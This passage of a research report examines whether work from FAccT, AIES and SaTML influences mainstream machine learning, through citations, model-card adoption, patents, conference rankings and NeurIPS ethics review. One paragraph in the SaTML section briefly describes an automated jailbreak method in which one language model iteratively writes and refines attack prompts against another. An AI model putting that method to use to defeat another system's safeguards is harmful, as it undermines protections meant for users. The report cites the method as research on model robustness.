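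Requiring coauthors from both fields is riskier. A student who knows nobody in the other field could not submit, however good her work. Others would add a colleague's name to meet the rule, so homophily would fall even if nobody had learned anything from the other field. IASEAI could instead help people find each other, for example by pairing accepted authors from different fields and paying for a short visit.

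Safety and ethics reviewers would notice different weaknesses in a paper, but they might disagree about what counts as evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and that only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. If reviewers from both fields had to approve every paper, the track could end up with cautious papers that neither field finds very interesting. An area chair who could overrule one objection would help, as would telling each reviewer which parts of the paper to judge.

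A joint track at NeurIPS or a language conference would reach many more of the people who write these papers, because they publish most of them there. But NeurIPS's organisers would have to agree to it, whereas IASEAI's organisers can change their own programme next year. IASEAI could start with a small trial in which a mixed panel and a panel from the paper's main field review the same papers separately. If the mixed panel accepted good papers that the other panel had rejected, IASEAI would have a much better case for proposing a joint track to NeurIPS.

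## Whether mainstream researchers cite, credit and use the work

Researchers can use each other's results without writing a paper together. Suppose an engineer at a large company reads a FAccT paper about programs that screen job applicants. She might cite it in her next NeurIPS paper, support its author when he applies for a job at her company, or start testing her own program separately on men and women, and she could do any one of these without the others.

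Reference lists would show how often mainstream researchers cite FAccT papers. One could measure career credit by comparing how hiring committees treat candidates who differ only in where they published. A change in practice is the hardest to measure because it requires a record of what engineers did before and after a paper came out, ideally with a comparison group of engineers whom the paper gave no reason to change.

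### Citations between the conferences

Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between FAccT, AIES or SaTML and the mainstream ML conferences. Roytburg and Miller had a collection of papers suitable for such a count but studied co-authorship instead, partly because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect sign of how people receive ideas. They acknowledge that co-authorship can't capture influence between people who don't work together.

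They also saw the direction of citations as a complication, but it would be the most useful evidence here. FAccT's engineers cite NeurIPS papers because many of their methods come from there. Citations from NeurIPS papers to FAccT papers would show whether the work has reached the mainstream.

A count of mainstream citations to FAccT would have to allow for the conference's size. FAccT published 890 of the 102,329 papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, or 0.87%, and would get the same share of citations if mainstream authors picked their references from the collection at random. But a paper on training models faster has no reason to cite FAccT, so a fairer test would use only the 1,038 NeurIPS papers on safety or ethics. If even those rarely cited FAccT, that would be good evidence that it is isolated from mainstream research.

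The citation map by Laufer and colleagues can't show whether mainstream researchers cite FAccT papers, because its groups correspond to topics, such as fairness and machine learning, or explainability. If a NeurIPS paper on fairness cites a FAccT paper on fairness, both are probably in the same group, so the citation looks internal. A lawyer's citation of a statistician may cross groups even though both published at FAccT. The map also leaves out mainstream papers with no link to FAccT, which a measure of isolation has to count.

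Google Scholar offers a rougher measure, the five-year h-index, or h5. A conference's h5 is the largest number h such that h of its papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR then had a much higher h5 than any other AI conference.

Much of such a lead can come from size. Suppose FAccT and NeurIPS papers are equally well cited, and at both conferences the share of papers with at least c citations is (10/c)², for any c of 10 or more. A conference with N papers then has an h-index of roughly the c that solves

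N × (10/c)² = c, so h ≈ (100N)^(1/3)

With the 890 FAccT papers and 15,407 NeurIPS papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, FAccT would have an h-index of 44. NeurIPS would have one of 115, 2.6 times as high, although its typical paper was cited no more than FAccT's.

Average citations per paper avoid this problem, but a single heavily cited paper can raise a small conference's average a great deal. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) covers seven large AI conferences, not including FAccT. NAACL, a language conference, had 2,540 papers with an average of 163 citations, while AAAI had 12,786 papers with an average of 56. But NAACL published BERT, one of the most cited papers in AI. The median would be a better guide to how the ordinary FAccT paper fares.

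### Three famous papers from FAccT

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented "Gender Shades" at the first FAT* in 2018. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

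Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test and presented the results at AIES in 2019 as "Actionable Auditing". All three companies had released new versions, which made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's got 31% of darker-skinned women wrong, and Kairos's got 23% wrong. This comparison is close to ideal because the original paper had given Amazon and Kairos no direct reason to change. Those three companies that improved had presumably reacted more to being named in public than to any citation.

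"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Margaret Mitchell, Raji, Gebru and others, appeared at FAT* in 2019 and proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, explaining what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes the format as a common convention on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In 2021, Mitchell joined the company that runs the website.

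*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about 67% of the models on the site have a card. It counted almost 1.25 million cards, with a median length of about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had one.

Developers are more likely to leave out the parts about ethics. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 18% had information on bias and 14% named their training data. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, probably better ones than average. More than 90% described the model's architecture, test results and computing requirements, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Developers mostly fill in what another engineer needs to run the model, whereas Mitchell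 and her colleagues also wanted them to report whether it works worse for some groups than for others.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru and others, led to Gebru's dispute with Google. It argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy and learn prejudices from text that nobody has checked, and that people read meaning into fluent output that has none. It recommended spending more on selecting and documenting training data.

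*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* became famous partly through the news. VentureBeat reported that by NeurIPS 2020, three months before the paper was published, some researchers were refusing to review Google's papers because of Gebru's dismissal. That same week, NeurIPS gave a best-paper award to the paper that introduced GPT-3, a very large language model. Other papers used the phrase "stochastic parrots" in their titles, such as *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023), but companies kept building larger models.

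Even a citation of this paper may not mean much. Roytburg and Miller cite it for a critique of the long-term philosophy behind much safety research, although the paper is mainly about the costs, data and output of language models. In a citation count, theirs would weigh the same as one from an engineer who had changed her training data because of the paper.

SaTML has nothing as famous, but one of its papers has clearly reached mainstream researchers. Patrick Chao, Alexander Robey and colleagues used one language model to write jailbreak prompts for another, read the replies and improve the prompts, often succeeding within twenty attempts. They put a preprint online in October 2023, and HarmBench, a set of standard tests presented at ICML in 2024, included their method before the paper was published at SaTML in 2025. Other researchers therefore took up the attack without the conference's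 help.

### Why famous papers are a poor guide

These three papers are just over 1% of the 224 that FAccT published at its first four meetings. Gebru was an author of all three, and she knew the engineers she wanted to persuade because she worked at Microsoft and then Google. The sociologist with interviews from a child-protection hotline probably doesn't know the engineers who would need persuading.

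Patents are another measure of use. According to *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), only 4.9% of fairness papers, from FAccT or elsewhere, had appeared in patents, but these papers received 25.5% of the academic citations to fairness research. On average, they had between six and seven times as many citations as the other fairness papers. Citations to privacy research were even more concentrated, as the 6.9% of papers that appeared in patents received 44.5% of them.

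Patents are an incomplete measure of a paper's influence on industry, because a company may use an idea without mentioning the paper, or may stop selling a product, which leaves no patent. Still, the figures suggest that the typical fairness paper has little visible effect on industry. The same may be true of the typical NeurIPS paper, so a low figure for FAccT alone would not show that holding a separate conference was the cause.

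### What a FAccT paper is worth on a CV

*Automating Ambiguity* calls acceptance at NeurIPS or ICML "a valuable commodity used to evaluate researchers". Committees that don't know a conference may look it up in a ranking. ICORE, an international ranking that began in Australia as CORE, gives A* to flagship conferences, A to excellent ones and B to those that are good to very good. It considers only conferences with at least ten full papers a year, which FAccT, AIES and SaTML all have.

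The best evidence that such grades affect careers comes from another branch of computing. In January 2026, ICORE downgraded ITP, a conference on checking mathematical proofs by computer, from A to B. In the forum discussion *Core Rankings 2026*, Srinivas (2026) complained that the grades influence hiring, grants and universities' travel money. Another participant added that in Poland they count towards the evaluation of institutions, and so towards their funding. In *Conference Rankings, Transparency, and Community*, Gigante (2026) also writes that a conference's rank can greatly affect careers.

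These people work in the fields that lost rank, so they may exaggerate. But people whose conferences do well seem to agree. After one conference got an A, a post on the recommender-systems blog *Venue Rankings* called the grade "a very usable sentence" for anyone explaining a conference to a committee.

ICORE's methods could put an interdisciplinary conference at a disadvantage. Participants in the forum discussion reported that its feedback on ITP focused on the h-indices of authors and committee members, and that its feedback on another conference treated an h-index of 25 as the mark of a top committee member. A respected law professor who writes one long article a year may never reach 25. By this standard, FAccT would hurt its ranking by inviting lawyers to review legal papers.

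A conference can also lose rank if nobody submits the information ICORE requires. In its latest round, ICORE required submissions from 34 conferences. Six did not respond, and ICORE moved four of these from A to B "based on limited data". A small conference run by volunteers could easily miss such a deadline.

CSRankings, a website popular with American departments and applicants, compares universities by counting their papers at a short list of leading conferences. The list includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but as of 2025 the site had no category for fairness or AI ethics. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* lists the conferences and journals its computer scientists consider acceptable in each area, and refers to CSRankings.

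Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning writes four good papers and publishes one at FAccT. A committee that counts only papers from a list of venues that omits FAccT will count three, and may prefer a candidate with four at ICML. A professor with forty papers can ignore this, but the student is likely to send ICML anything it might accept and save FAccT for work that ICML would reject.

She might do better in a different kind of department. The UT Austin School of Information calls FAccT "the leading interdisciplinary venue" for research on the social effects of algorithms, in an announcement of its own researchers' papers. A committee there would presumably value her FAccT paper at least as highly as the others. Publishing at FAccT is therefore a disadvantage mainly for people who want jobs in ordinary computer science departments, including many of those best placed to connect the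 two fields.

### Ethics statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that computer scientists discuss both the possible harms and benefits of their work, and that reviewers expect them to. NeurIPS adopted a similar rule for its 2020 meeting. Its call, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required a statement of each paper's "potential broader impact" and warned that NeurIPS might reject papers on ethical grounds, regardless of their scientific quality.

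*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) studied the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words, and the longest statement, in the GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words. About 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, often with a phrase such as "not applicable". Authors declined in a quarter of the papers on theory, compared with 1% of those on social aspects of machine learning. Authors wrote more about benefits than harms.

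NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year. Since 2021, authors have filled in a checklist instead. The 2021 version asked whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors had wanted more guidance and more freedom, but a checklist is easier to complete without much thought.

Ethics review has lasted longer. In 2020 an ethics adviser and a pool of 22 reviewers assessed 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns, according to the NeurIPS chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity (2021). *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, explains that the following year ethics reviewers looked at flagged papers whether or not they were likely to be accepted. The table adds figures for 2022 from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022)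 and for 2023 from NeurIPS. The 2023 figure also includes papers on datasets, which NeurIPS reviews separately.

| Year | Papers sent to ethics review | Ethics reviewers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 419 | 128 | — |
| 2023 | 502 | — | — |

In 2021, ethics review determined or delayed the decisions on nine main-track papers out of 9,122 submissions. It may have influenced more papers, since authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews and some made significant improvements.

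Whether a paper was flagged for ethics also depended partly on luck. NeurIPS had two separate committees review 882 papers that year. One committee flagged 23 for ethics and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but still rarely. The ethics reviewers were more consistent, but when two of them read the same paper, they disagreed roughly a quarter of the time about whether it raised any ethical issue.

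NeurIPS adopted a formal code of ethics in April 2023. Its current call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) says that ordinary reviewers and area chairs flag papers for ethics review, and that ethics reviewers each read up to five and suggest changes. The ordinary committee alone decides which papers to accept. It may reject a paper for gross violations of the code, but NeurIPS describes this as rare.

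ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main natural language processing conferences, took much of its checklist from the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as a reason for starting internal ethics reviews. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) objects that conferences intervene only after the research is finished, and proposes a review near the start, while researchers can still change their data or methods.

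### Did FAccT researchers shape these rules?

Formally, the rules came from within NeurIPS, whose programme chairs introduced the statement and whose board asked for ethics guidelines. But many of the people who then worked on the rules also belonged to the dedicated conferences. Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* describes a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS 2020. Barocas, who had co-founded FAT/ML, helped organise it with Raji, Ashurst and Stuart Russell, now president of IASEAI. The NeurIPS 2021 chairs took views from this workshop into account when they replaced the statement with a checklist.

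Raji, a co-author of "Model Cards", helped write the 2021 guidelines and co-chaired the ethics review in 2021 and 2022. In both years, ethics reviewers sometimes recommended that authors document their data or models better, which is close to what she and her colleagues proposed at FAT* in 2019. Emanuel Moss, one of the two chairs for 2026, co-wrote a FAccT paper on assessing the impact of algorithms.

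A 2021 paper from AIES, a dedicated conference, also had some influence. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues say they made the guidance more concrete in response to several requests, and cite the paper, in which Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analyzed 300 of the 2020 statements.

FAccT deserves at most part of the credit for these rules. Hecht's proposal came from elsewhere in computing, and the first ethics adviser, Iason Gabriel, was a philosopher at DeepMind. Raji and Barocas might have done the same work for NeurIPS if FAccT had never existed. But their experience at FAccT probably made them obvious people to ask, and they could influence NeurIPS because they had kept going to it.

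### Publishing in both places

Researchers can take part in more than one conference, which is the usual reply to the FAccT member who feared that the conference might isolate people whose work starts from social values. Raji presented a method for auditing algorithms inside companies at FAT* in 2020, and a paper criticising AI benchmarks at NeurIPS in 2021. Hardt has also moved between NeurIPS, FAT/ML and SaTML.

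Anyone who surveys fairness research has to read both the dedicated conferences and the general machine learning ones. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) collected fairness papers up to June 2021 from FAccT and AIES, and from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and others. The field therefore publishes in both places, but this doesn't show how many individual researchers do. Acuna and Liang come closer to measuring that. They found that about a quarter of FAccT and AIES authors had also published at large computing conferences, though their data stop in 2020 and include conferences outside machine learning.

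Even if the figure still holds, three-quarters of the authors had not published at any of those conferences. Some were probably students who had not yet had time. Others were lawyers and social scientists whose work NeurIPS would be unlikely to accept, and the reply barely applies to them. The sociologist who interviewed hotline staff can publish at FAccT, but she probably needs someone like Raji to bring her findings to engineers at NeurIPS.
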